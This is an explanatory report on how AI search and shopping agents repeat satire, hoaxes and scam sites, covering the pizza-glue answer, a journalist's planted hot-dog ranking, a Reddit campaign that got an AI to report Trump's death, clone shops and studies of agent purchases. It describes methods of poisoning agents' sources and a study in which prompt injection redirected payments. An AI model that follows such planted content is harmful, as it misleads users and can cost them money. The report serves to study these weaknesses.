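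Whether people's searches returned unreliable sites depended heavily on the words they used. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included this phrase, 63% returned unreliable sites, while searches that included "famine" but not "engineered famine" returned none. The phrase had created a data void, and an agent could encounter the same problem if its user pastes in a headline and it searches for the most distinctive words.

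Searching also increased belief in true articles, by 15 points in the last experiment and by 23 points for true articles from low-quality sites. People seem to treat any matching coverage as confirmation. That works when the story is true, but low-quality sites often copy one another, so five matching pages may all come from one source.

These results fit the Stanford study better than they first appear to. The fact-checkers searched for the organisation behind a page and chose carefully among the results. Aslett and colleagues gave people much less guidance, and some just pasted the headline into the search engine. In an earlier study that Wineburg and McGrew cite, researchers watched more than 100 college students search online and found that most judged a site's credibility by its Google ranking, trusting higher-ranked sites more.

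### Are people really better than models?

Few studies have ordinary people and search agents judge the same pages. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) comes fairly close. It compares LLMs' ratings of 2,302 news outlets with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that rate news sites. But these organisations use professional raters who follow set criteria and judge whole outlets rather than individual pages. The comparison therefore can't show whether a model would spot a parody or whether an ordinary visitor would do better.

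The claim that people cope better therefore rests mostly on the cues that software loses, and on separate studies of people and of models. It is convincing for obvious jokes, which people can often recognize from one look at the site, but much weaker for a polished site on an unfamiliar subject. Most of the Stanford students had every cue in the table and still chose the wrong site, so an agent that checked who ran each site might well have done better.

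### When people see only the answer

Whatever advantage people have depends on seeing the page. Suppose a satirical blog claims that a council candidate wants to freeze rents at their 1974 level and pay landlords in vegetables. If an agent reports only the rent freeze, in its usual even tone, the user has no reason to suspect a joke. The citation may include the blog's name, but the user has to recognise it or open the link to learn that the claim is satire.

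Few people open the sources cited in AI search summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page included an AI summary, they clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. Without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. The typical summary was 67 words long, which leaves little room for doubts about a source.

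Searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't, because Google shows summaries more often for long queries and for questions. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a fuller analysis of the same data. The differences remained, but they couldn't show that the summaries caused the differences. Some clicks on cited sources may also be missing, because they counted only the first three sources in each summary and collected the results pages in April, after the searches had taken place.

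A later randomised experiment provided better evidence. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 American users of the Chrome browser in January 2026 and followed them for two weeks. A browser extension removed the AI Overviews for one group and left Google unchanged for another. In searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks per search on ordinary links to outside websites, while those for whom it was hidden averaged 0.61. The share of searches with no such click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. In searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

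In a later version of their analysis, Agarwal and Sen revised their estimate of the fall in clicks from 38% to 39.8%. They also found that links inside the overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with an overview, people clicked on a cited source roughly three times per 100 such searches. This is more than Pew found, but still hardly anyone checks the sources, and some of the people who clicked were probably just looking for more to read.

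The problem may also be growing. Overviews appeared in 18% of searches in Pew's March 2025 data and in about 42% in the 2026 experiment, though the two samples differ. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate by the research firm SparkToro that as many as 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a website. That figure covers all searches, with or without a summary, so it is weaker evidence about checking than the experiment.

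Agarwal and Sen also sent a third group to AI Mode, where people converse with a model instead of getting the usual results page. Those who stayed in this group clicked through to websites even less often than people who saw ordinary Google results with overviews. But many dropped out or bypassed the extension, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

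## How do parodies and hoaxes end up in an agent's answer?

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and people soon noticed that some of the answers came from jokes. Since then, a journalist and a group of pranksters have deliberately got made-up stories into agents' answers.

### Glue on pizza and rocks to eat

For pizza cheese that won't stay on, one of Google's AI Overviews recommended adding about an eighth of a cup of "non-toxic glue" to the sauce. Fortune (2024) found almost the same words in an 11-year-old joke on the discussion site Reddit, and the technology news site 404 Media traced the advice to the same user. In *AI Overviews*, a post about the errors, Google blamed sarcastic content from discussion forums. Forums are often useful because people there describe what worked for them. The joke took the same form as real advice, offering a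 confident solution to a common cooking problem.

Another overview answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" *Google's AI search setback*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, reports that the overview suggested one to three rocks a day when the newsletter's reporter tried the question. The idea came from satire in The Onion. Google says practically nobody had asked the question before and hardly any serious page discussed it, so this was a data void. A company that makes geological software had republished the satire on its website, where people don't expect jokes, and the overview linked to that copy.

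Google argued that AI Overviews don't generally make things up, and that most errors come from misread queries, misread language or a shortage of good pages. That seems right for both of these answers, since the model found a page that matched the question and summarised it accurately. But this means Google's promise to show only information that top web results support gives little protection when the top result is a joke.

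Some of the worst examples were fakes. Screenshots of overviews about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant spread widely, but Google said those overviews never appeared. Anyone who counts errors from screenshots will therefore count too many. Google also reported that fewer than one in 7 million queries with an overview produced content that broke its policies. That figure excludes overviews that were wrong without being harmful or obscene, so it isn't an error rate.

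The company made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, showed less satire and humour in overviews, and relied less on posts by ordinary users where they might mislead. These changes applied to whole classes of queries but didn't end the problem immediately. On 12 June, *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still described glue on pizza as a persistent recommendation.

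Google bombing was a prank from when links had more influence on search rankings. People linked to George W. Bush's official biography with the words "miserable failure", and by 2005 it was the top result for that phrase. A user who clicked on it still got the real biography from the White House website and could work out that somebody was joking, whereas the glue answer gave the user the joke itself as advice.

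### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, set out to fool AI systems, which the glue and rock jokes were never meant to do. Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation, had told him that a single blog post could change the answers ChatGPT and Google gave. He describes the test in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

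Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at a made-up championship in South Dakota. He put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs, followed by some real reporters, who had agreed to be included, and some invented ones. The article took him about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*.

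Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were all repeating the ranking. Google's products used Germain's text almost word for word. Claude didn't repeat it, but Gizmodo observed that Claude may simply have been slower to find the page. One query about one hoax can't rule that out, so it is weak evidence that Claude judges sources better.

At first the chatbots' answers sometimes included a warning that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then added the words "this is not satire" to his page, and Landymore reports in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* that this seemed to work. If it did, the models gave the author's statement more weight than the clues that had correctly prompted the warnings. But Germain had no unchanged copy of the page for comparison, and chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so the warnings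 might have become rarer anyway.

Ray told the BBC that AI chatbots are much easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago. The hot-dog test alone doesn't show this. Hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so the page would probably have ranked first in an ordinary search too. But unlike a visitor to Germain's site, someone who reads only the chatbot's answer can't see that the author named himself champion.

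Germain repeated the trick with a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. During the interview, Scientific American's host googled the subject and got an overview that praised two officers Germain had invented, one in Portland and one in Miami. The BBC had already published his hot-dog story by then, so the publicity hadn't led Google to make a general fix.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, had less success. She published an article about a later contest that she had supposedly won, but the chatbot she tested still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects this was because more pages contained his claim: his own article, several blog posts, and the BBC story. The BBC story called the claim false but also repeated it on a well-known site, so if he is right, the debunking helped the hoax for a while.

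### What happened after the story spread

When Gizmodo later asked the same kind of question, Google now answered in its overview that there were "no prominent tech journalists known for competitive hot dog eating". After further questions, it mentioned a case of misinformation, but attributed it to "a recent study" and linked to neither Germain's page nor the BBC story. The correction was roughly accurate, but the user couldn't easily check it.

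ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions, all well-known technology journalists, with Kara Swisher in first place, and said it had no real data. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT said Germain's title came from a single misleading or humorous source, and linked to his page and several follow-ups.

The answers may have improved because the companies fixed the fault or because the web had changed. Google and OpenAI had told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. But before the story spread, a search found one page on the subject, and afterwards it found several that explained the hoax. An agent with no new defences could have given better answers just by reading those pages. Most hoaxes never become a BBC story, so they won't be corrected this way.

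### The president and the rabies bite

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. The answer came from Search Assist, an optional feature that, according to DuckDuckGo, scans the web, generates a brief answer and links to one or two sources.

The story began on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the forum has about 45,000 members and was created in January 2026. It calls itself the world's leading source of accurate and verified information. Dozens of posts mourned Vance's supposed death from rabies, and commenters kept up the pretence. Someone also forged a tribute from Trump's account on Truth Social, his own social network.

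Another post extended the story to the president. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* quotes its opening: "Donald Trump has died of a rabies infection on Sunday, June 7, 2026." A website called WKNA49 then published the story as news. It claimed that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had advised Trump that a bite from the infected Vance would give him something like superpowers.

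WKNA49 looked like the site of a local television station in West Virginia. According to RTVI's Russian-language report *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа*, it was a fake outlet full of AI-generated stories, some illustrated with screenshots from r/poisonai. Tom's Guide called it "an official news channel" in an article about how badly AI systems check their sources, even though the writer already knew the story was false.

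AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an ABC News report, although several reports describe it as drawn from Reddit. According to RTVI, the ABC report was about a man in Ohio who had died of rabies, and it didn't mention Trump or Vance. The claim therefore originated in the Reddit posts, and WKNA49 passed it on. Search Assist may also have read the posts directly, but the citations don't show that it did.

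How users phrased the question probably mattered too. *DuckDuckGo's AI Assistant Claims Trump and Vance Have Died from Rabies*, an article in the conservative American outlet The Western Journal, describes a screenshot in which someone asks, "When did Trump die of rabies?" The wording implies that he did, so a search for those words favours pages that say so. Someone who asked whether Trump was alive might well have got a correct answer.

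DuckDuckGo replied on Reddit, "Ok, we got ducked on this one." The company said that someone had deliberately tricked Search Assist. It fixed the answer and promised updates for similar situations, but didn't explain what had gone wrong inside the system. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists the outside models that the company's AI products used, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Mistral Small 3 and GPT-5.4 nano. Most of these are small, cheap models, so the mistake is little evidence of how the strongest models would perform.

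Some other systems apparently did better. RTVI reports that members of r/poisonai complained, in character, about AI models that answered that Vance was alive and called his death satirical disinformation, and one member demanded that Google do something about it. These posts are jokes and therefore weak evidence, but the complaint would make little sense if every model had presented the story as true.

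### How the cases compare

| Case | What its makers wanted | Pages behind the claim | Pages that pointed the other way | Did the agent name its source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glue on pizza | To amuse other Reddit users | One forum post | Plenty of ordinary pizza advice | Unclear; reporters matched the wording |
| Eating rocks | To amuse readers of The Onion | One article and a republished copy | Hardly any | Yes, it linked to the copy |
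| Hot-dog ranking | To show that agents repeat hoaxes | One page at first | None until the BBC story | ChatGPT did later, Google didn't |
| Trump and rabies | To make AI systems repeat nonsense | Many forum posts and a fake news story | Daily coverage of a living president | Yes, along with an irrelevant ABC report |

The shortage of good pages explains the rocks and the hot dogs, but not the glue. Many pages give sound advice about cheese that slides off pizza, but very few warn against glue, because no cook expects to need the warning. An agent that looks for a page contradicting the joke won't find one, so it has to notice instead that no serious recipe mentions glue.

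The lack of other coverage should also have counted strongly against the rabies story. If a president had died, news organisations around the world would have reported it within the hour, but this claim appeared only in a single article on an obscure local site, more than two weeks after the supposed death. A person would realise this at once, and an agent could too by running one more search for recent news about Trump.

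Counting sources would not have helped much, because the sources were not independent. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) suggests that the fake news story served as corroboration for the Reddit posts, but the story had copied its claim from those posts, and the dozens of posts were all part of one joke. Aslett and colleagues found that people made a similar mistake when they treated matching articles from low-quality sites as confirmation.

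Naming sources helped only people who opened the links. The ABC link may even have made DuckDuckGo's answer more convincing to people who didn't, because ABC is a well-known broadcaster.

These cases are weak evidence of how often agents fail, because reporters write about an agent that recommends glue and have no reason to write about the many that ignore a joke. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more systematic test, run with NewsGuard. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true or didn't challenge a false premise in the question. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, although AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results linked to them.

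This is good evidence that agents don't believe everything they find. But the two failure rates measure different things, because a list of links can't challenge a premise. Foreign propaganda is also easier for a chatbot to check than a fresh hoax, because journalists and fact-checkers have often written about it. Nobody had written a rebuttal of Germain's ranking on the day he published it.

### Why recognising satire in a test is easier

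Software has been able to separate satire from news in laboratory tests for years. In *Fake News or Truth?*, Rubin, Conroy and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier on features of 360 news articles. About 90% of the articles it flagged were satirical, and it caught 84% of the satire. One of its most useful features was "absurdity", which the researchers measured by checking whether new people or places appeared in the last sentence. This is a statistical sign of a comic ending, but it doesn't test whether a claim is sensible, such as advice to eat rocks.

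McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, identified a more serious problem with the common practice of labelling articles by publisher, so that everything from The Onion counts as satire and everything from The Guardian as news. A model can then score well by learning each publisher's house style, and may fail on a publisher it has never seen. McHardy and colleagues trained a model on German news while penalising it for learning features that identify the publisher. It detected satire about as well as without the penalty, so the language of the articles must contain signs of satire beyond the publisher's style.

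Current LLMs should do much better than these classifiers on absurd claims, because their training data covers a great deal about the world. ChatGPT and Google's products evidently had some ability to recognise Germain's joke, since they sometimes mentioned without being asked that it might be one. But a good score on a labelled test wouldn't show that an agent can handle satire in search results.

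In a test, a tester asks the model whether an article is satire and gives it the whole text. An agent answering a user's question about pizza has to consider whether a page is satire without being prompted, while it looks for information about cheese, and its search tool may pass on only an extract.

Satire is also much rarer in search results than in most tests of satire detectors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of satirical pages and wrongly flags 5% of serious ones. In a test with 500 of each, it flags 450 satirical pages and 25 serious ones, so about 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1 in 200 search results is satirical, then among 10,000 results it catches 45 of the 50 satirical pages but also flags about 498 serious ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. A developer who saw the agent discarding so many good pages would make the detector less sensitive, and it would then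 miss more satire.

Finally, satire tests use writers who aren't trying to beat the detector. The Onion wants its readers to get the joke, so it leaves clues. Germain wrote his page to pass as a real ranking, and he edited it when chatbots began treating it as suspect. The members of r/poisonai stay in character even in the comments, where a reader would normally look for someone admitting the joke. The writing style no longer shows that pages like these are false, so an agent has to check whether the championship took place or the president is dead.

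## How do agents go wrong when judging what is for sale?

To recommend a waterproof jacket for under £100, an agent has to judge whether the jacket exists, whether the shop has it in stock, whether the shop is who it claims to be, whether the customer will pay the advertised price, and whether the praise for the jacket is independent of the seller. Getting even one of these wrong can cost the user money, and a different kind of page causes each mistake.

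| Judgement | Pages that mislead the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product exist? | Invented reviews, news stories and company profiles | A blog praises a jacket that nobody makes |
| Does this seller have it? | Outdated pages; keyword-stuffed pages | A page still lists a jacket that sold out last winter |
| Is the seller who it claims to be? | Clone sites | A site copies an outdoor brand's name and logo, takes the money and sends nothing |
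| Is the price real? | Outdated pages; advertisements that hide later charges | A "free" jacket comes with a monthly subscription |
| Is the recommendation independent? | Advertisements presented as advice | A maker publishes a list of the ten best jackets and puts its own first |

Most tests so far concern clone sites and invented companies. There is less evidence about stock and prices, although Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT et Gemini peuvent vous diriger vers de faux sites marchands* mentions a September 2026 study by the firm Infatica that found chatbots imprecise about both. One likely reason is that agents seldom cite brands' own pages, where this information is most reliable. Search Engine Journal's *AI Tools Recommend Brands But Cite Other Sites, Data Shows* reports that such pages made up only 2.8% of 1,851 sources cited by Google's AI Mode, ChatGPT and Perplexity. The count comes from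 Shero Commerce, an agency that sells search and AI services to online shops.

### From a list of shops to the open web

The first shopping agents avoided some of these problems because a person chose the shops. In 1997, *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*, by Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld, presented ShopBot, a program that took the home pages of several online stores and learned automatically how to shop at each. It was designed to handle web pages written for people, with few labels that a program can use. ShopBot didn't have to check whether a store was genuine, because whoever supplied the list had presumably done so already.

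Jango, a commercial program built on technology from the same university, did more of the shopping. According to the University of Washington's *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on-line shopping* (1997), it searched the web for a product, compiled a report of vendors, prices and reviews, and could initiate an order. Agents that help people buy things have therefore existed for nearly thirty years.

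Search advertising later let any seller buy a place near the top of the results. In September 2006 Ben Edelman, who studied the economics of online advertising, collected advertisements on Google. Skype's developer gave the program away, but a search for "Skype" returned half a dozen advertisers who charged for it. All of them described it as free. The product existed and buyers could get it, so only the advertised price was false.

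Other advertisements could mislead people about the product or its price. People who searched for Spybot, a security program, saw offers from companies called SpyWareBot and SpyBoot, which sold something else. Ringtone sellers promised "free" ringtones but mentioned a subscription of $9.99 a month in the fine print. Edelman thought that experienced users would recognise these as bad deals, but that beginners and people in a hurry might not. An agent that read only the snippet might not recognise them either.

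Edelman also worked out who profited. Suppose a site charges $38 for Skype and sells one copy for every 38 people who click on its advertisement. Each click is then worth $1 to the site. If ten similar sites bid against each other for the top position, they push the price of a click towards $1. In his simulation, Google received 71% of the advertisers' gross profit, or about $27 of the $38. The figure depends on his assumptions about how advertisers bid, but it explains why a search company might be slow to remove such sellers.

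### Clone shops

A clone site has to copy a brand that people are looking for, and it works best when the real shop is hard to find. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer, closed in 2026 and the clothing company Next acquired it. Ask Silver, a service that checks possible scams for consumers, then found clones of the Russell & Bromley website among AI shopping results. According to TechChannel News' *Cloned retail sites seep into AI shopping results*, the clones copied the company's branding, pictures and product descriptions, and some offered discounts of up to 80%. Their addresses included "therussellbromleyofficial" and "russellandbromleylondon".

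Anna Jones, a co-founder of Ask Silver, suggested that someone might have "poisoned" the underlying model with cloned pages, fake reviews and automated forum posts. A simpler possible explanation is that agents found the clones through ordinary searches, which would not require anyone to have tampered with the training data. People kept searching for the shop after it closed, and the clones' addresses combine its name with words a shopper might add, such as "official" or "London". Ask Silver has an interest in publicising scams, and its examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

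In June 2026, the cybersecurity firm Netcraft put nearly 3,000 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (*Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, 2026). Most asked how to log in to an account with a large bank or retailer. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links, of which 0.28% (about 58) led to malicious sites. Because a typical answer had seven links, the share of answers with at least one malicious link was higher, at 1.7%.

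Perplexity returned the most malicious links. In one answer, Copilot's first link led to a fake Wells Fargo login page at an address that misspelt the bank's name. Netcraft also asked for the official website of Kohl's, an American department store. This is one of the easiest questions a shopper could ask, and the answer has been on the web for decades, but one agent recommended a fake shop that could take a customer's money or card details.

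In an earlier Netcraft test, in 2025, 34% of the sites that AI assistants cited didn't belong to the brand in question. That figure isn't comparable with the 1.7%, because many of the 2025 addresses were unused ones that a model had made up, whereas the 2026 test counted live sites under a criminal's control. Netcraft's report recommends that brands find and remove such sites, which is a service Netcraft sells.

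Podqi, which sells brand protection, and Gauge, which analyses AI search, ran the largest shopping test. In September 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, from small labels to Birkenstock and Lululemon. The questions included where to buy a brand and whether it ships internationally, according to *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

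Across the three services, 57% of the answers that named a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment, and 9% warned the user. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its answers that named a risky site. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026), a Chinese-language report, puts the size of the test at 6,795 answers, or 2,265 from each service. That works out to roughly 610 answers that named a risky site, about 55 of which included a warning. About 43 of the warnings came from ChatGPT, so Perplexity and Gemini together warned users only about 12 times in roughly 430 answers that named a risky site.

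However, "risky" is a broad category. Podqi classed 718 of the 4,437 web domains it checked as risky, but 367 of these were inactive. An inactive site can't take anyone's money, although a fraudster might register the address later. The other 351 were suspected fakes, and some of the risky sites appeared to sell counterfeit goods. The headline percentages therefore overstate how often a shopper would have reached a working scam. Podqi also wrote the questions itself, so its figures don't measure how often real shoppers see these sites.

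According to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*, questions about regional websites and international delivery produced risky sites in 16% of answers, more than any other type of question. Some chatbots presented a regional shop for a brand that had none in that country. Such questions run into a data void, since a company without a Dutch shop, for example, rarely publishes a page saying that it has none. A search for the shop therefore favours sites that falsely claim to be it.

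Smaller brands have a similar problem. ID.nl's *Slecht winkeladvies door ChatGPT en Gemini* reports that risky sites appeared about twice as often for lesser-known brands as for large, well-known ones. This may partly explain why Podqi's results differ from Netcraft's, since Netcraft asked about some of the world's largest companies. The results may also differ because Netcraft counted only malicious links, while Podqi included dead addresses.

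Google responded to Podqi's findings by pointing out that Gemini links to its sources so that users can check its answers. The Pew study found that few people open such links. Even opening one may not help here, because the source is the clone site, and a good clone looks like the real shop.

Neither test compared the agents with ordinary search results, where people also find clones. In *AI makes it easier to code websites, including ones that scam consumers* (McCarty Carino, 2026), the reporter recalls coming across a probable fake after she searched Google for an Italian hair-care brand. Netcraft had identified 100,000 AI-generated sites that imitated almost 200 brands in the previous year.

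Some evidence favours the agents. In slides for a security conference, Luo (2025) reports that all the AI search engines in one study were vulnerable to malicious sites, but that they became safer than traditional search engines after the researchers contacted the companies. The companies may have blocked only the sites that the researchers reported. Even so, it remains unproven that agents are worse than ordinary search at avoiding fake shops.

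### Lists that put their own maker first

A seller can mislead an agent under its own name. For example, it can publish an article on its website called "The ten best waterproof jackets", describe nine rivals fairly, and put its own jacket first. Germain's hot-dog ranking had the same form, but he also invented the contest.

Such a list suits an agent very well. Its title matches the question almost word for word, and it already contains the comparison that the agent would otherwise have to make across ten websites. The seller can also bias the order without making false claims by choosing what to compare. For instance, if the seller's jacket is light but leaks, the seller can rank jackets by weight.

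Few people have measured how often these lists change a recommendation, but marketers clearly think the lists are worth writing. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) advises companies to publish comparison pages and notes that Samsung's buying guides appear widely in AI search. He adds that AI assistants are more likely to cite pages whose titles closely match the question. The incentive is also growing. CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* cites an Adobe report that visits to shopping sites from AI sources rose almost sevenfold in 2025.

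Simply preferring third-party sources wouldn't solve the problem. A jacket maker's list is a third-party page about the nine rival jackets on it, so an agent might cite it as independent evidence about any of them. The agent might also find the same maker at the top of another site's list and not notice that the maker pays that site a commission.

### Companies that don't exist

Fractl (2026), a digital marketing agency, tested how little evidence an agent needs before it recommends a company. In more than 6,000 runs with nine models, it varied the contents of realistic sets of search results. In one experiment, described by ConsumerAffairs, the results included five real companies and one that Fractl had made up, with no website, customers or history. Six of the nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. Two others did so less often or added caveats. Only Claude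 Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently left the company out and explained that it couldn't verify it.

The test is less damning than it sounds, because a model that names every company it receives would recommend the fake in 100% of runs without judging it. The rate means little unless it is compared with the rates for the five real companies. Fractl also wrote the search results and gave them to the models. To fool an agent on the real web, someone would first have to get a page about the company into the results. A real agent could also search for the company's name and notice that almost nothing came up, which is the check that Fractl's head of digital PR recommends to shoppers.

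Still, the experiment shows that most of the models assume that a company exists when its description appears among descriptions of real ones. Fable 5's result suggests that developers can correct this weakness. Fractl's business is making companies more visible, so it benefits when clients believe that a small amount of published material can win a recommendation.

Makosiewicz ran the other well-known test, this time on the open web. He works for Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking what AI systems write about a brand. He invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei, built its website in about an hour, and priced one paperweight at $8,251. Then he asked eight AI products 56 questions, many of which assumed something false, such as that a celebrity had endorsed the paperweights.

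In the first round, the company's own site was the only source. Two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly. Perplexity failed about 40% of them and sometimes confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. Copilot accepted many of the false assumptions and, when asked why everyone was praising the paperweights, made up reasons. Gemini and Google's AI Mode often refused to treat the company as real.

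Makosiewicz then added an official FAQ that denied the rumours, and planted three false accounts that contradicted it and one another. The first was a glossy blog post about 23 "master artisans" in a fictional Californian city. The second was a Reddit discussion with a supposed insider from a workshop in Seattle. The third was an article written as an investigation and posted on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. It exposed the obvious lies in the other accounts, then added new lies, including a founder called Jennifer Lawson and a warehouse in Portland.

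The fake investigation worked best. Gemini, AI Mode, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot all relied on it over the official answers. In the first round, Gemini's answers had questioned whether the company existed, but now they gave its founder, city and number of employees. Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37% to 39% of their answers. The two versions of ChatGPT did so in under 7% of theirs and cited the official page in 84%. Makosiewicz thinks the models accepted the article because it first debunked other sources. That is plausible, but he didn't test the same article without the debunking.

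The official page was also at a disadvantage because it was less specific. For example, the company declined to give sales figures there, while the fake accounts gave exact numbers. If a user asks how many paperweights the company sells, only the fakes appear to answer the question. The test may therefore show a preference for specific answers more than a preference for Medium over official pages.

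The scoring is also open to objections. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* reports criticism by a writer named Montti, who pointed out that Xarumei had none of the signals that surround a real brand. Perplexity could reasonably have taken the name for a misspelling of Xiaomi. Claude got full marks for scepticism for denying that the company existed, but it had never read the site and would presumably have treated a real new company the same way. Because the company was invented, the models also had no true account of it to choose. The "official" page was as fictional as the others, although an agent had good reason to give it more weight on what the company claimed about itself.

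These objections matter less for small companies than for famous ones. A false story about Samsung would appear among thousands of other pages, while a workshop that opened last month may have only its own site and a forum post. Customers asking about the workshop would get roughly the same answers as Makosiewicz did.

### When the agent does the buying

If an agent only recommends a shop, its user may still notice something odd before paying, but the user has no such chance when the agent chooses and buys by itself. Two studies from 2025 tested what influences such purchases.

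Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and had AI models choose among products on a page. They randomly changed each product's position, price, rating and badges, so that a badge carried no information about quality. They then estimated how much each feature changed the model's choice. In their formula, a feature with weight b multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^b. If a product's original chance is p, its new chance is

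p × e^b / (p × e^b + 1 − p)

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge had a weight of 1.06, which multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by e^1.06, or about 2.89. A product that the model chose 10% of the time would therefore rise to 0.289 / (0.289 + 0.9), or 24.3%. The table shows how several changes affect a product that starts at 10%. The last row is calculated from the study's price weights.

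| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Raise the price by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

The models behaved sensibly in some ways. They preferred cheaper and better-rated products and were less likely to choose advertised ones. Low-stock tags either had no clear effect or, with Gemini, made a purchase less likely. *I used ChatGPT to shop online*, from Tom's Guide, lists messages such as "Only 1 left!" among the signs of a fake store, so the agents may have been harder to rush with such messages than people are.

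But they gave the platform's badge a lot of weight. For Claude Sonnet 4, it made up for a price 92% higher, so a £50 product could cost £96 with the badge and sell just as well. Human shoppers also respond to badges, and relying on them is reasonable if the platform awards them carefully. It becomes dangerous when a seller can display a badge that means little. Edelman compared websites with and without a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of trustworthy sites, and found that the certified ones were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Because TRUSTe's checks were lax, the seal attracted the sites that most needed help to appear trustworthy.

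A product's position also had a large effect, which differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. Moving it to the top left corner produced only half that increase. Neither replacing the web page with a plain text list nor instructing the models to ignore position removed the bias. Instructing them to prioritise price did make them more sensitive to price and less influenced by badges.

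Allouah and colleagues then tested how much a seller could gain by rewriting a product's description, which parts of the study call its title. They asked a second model to suggest changes without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Market share did not change significantly in three quarters of the cases, but a few gains were very large. After a single rewrite, GPT-4.1 bought one mouse pad 21.8 percentage points more often.

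Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, did test false claims. Their simulated market, which Microsoft released as open-source software, has AI agents on both sides. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or building contractors, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, and pays for an order. The customer's benefit from a purchase is

U = V × F − P

where V is what the order is worth to the customer, F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. The researchers set V at twice the average price. If a meal averages $20, a suitable one at $18 is worth 40 − 18 = $22 to the customer, while a $15 meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they asked for is a loss of $15.

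Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. One description claimed a Michelin listing and other fake credentials, another made up reviews and 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two more used prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the false claims. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate. Fake credentials and reviews brought a business more payments from the two small models, and prompt injection often redirected all the payments.

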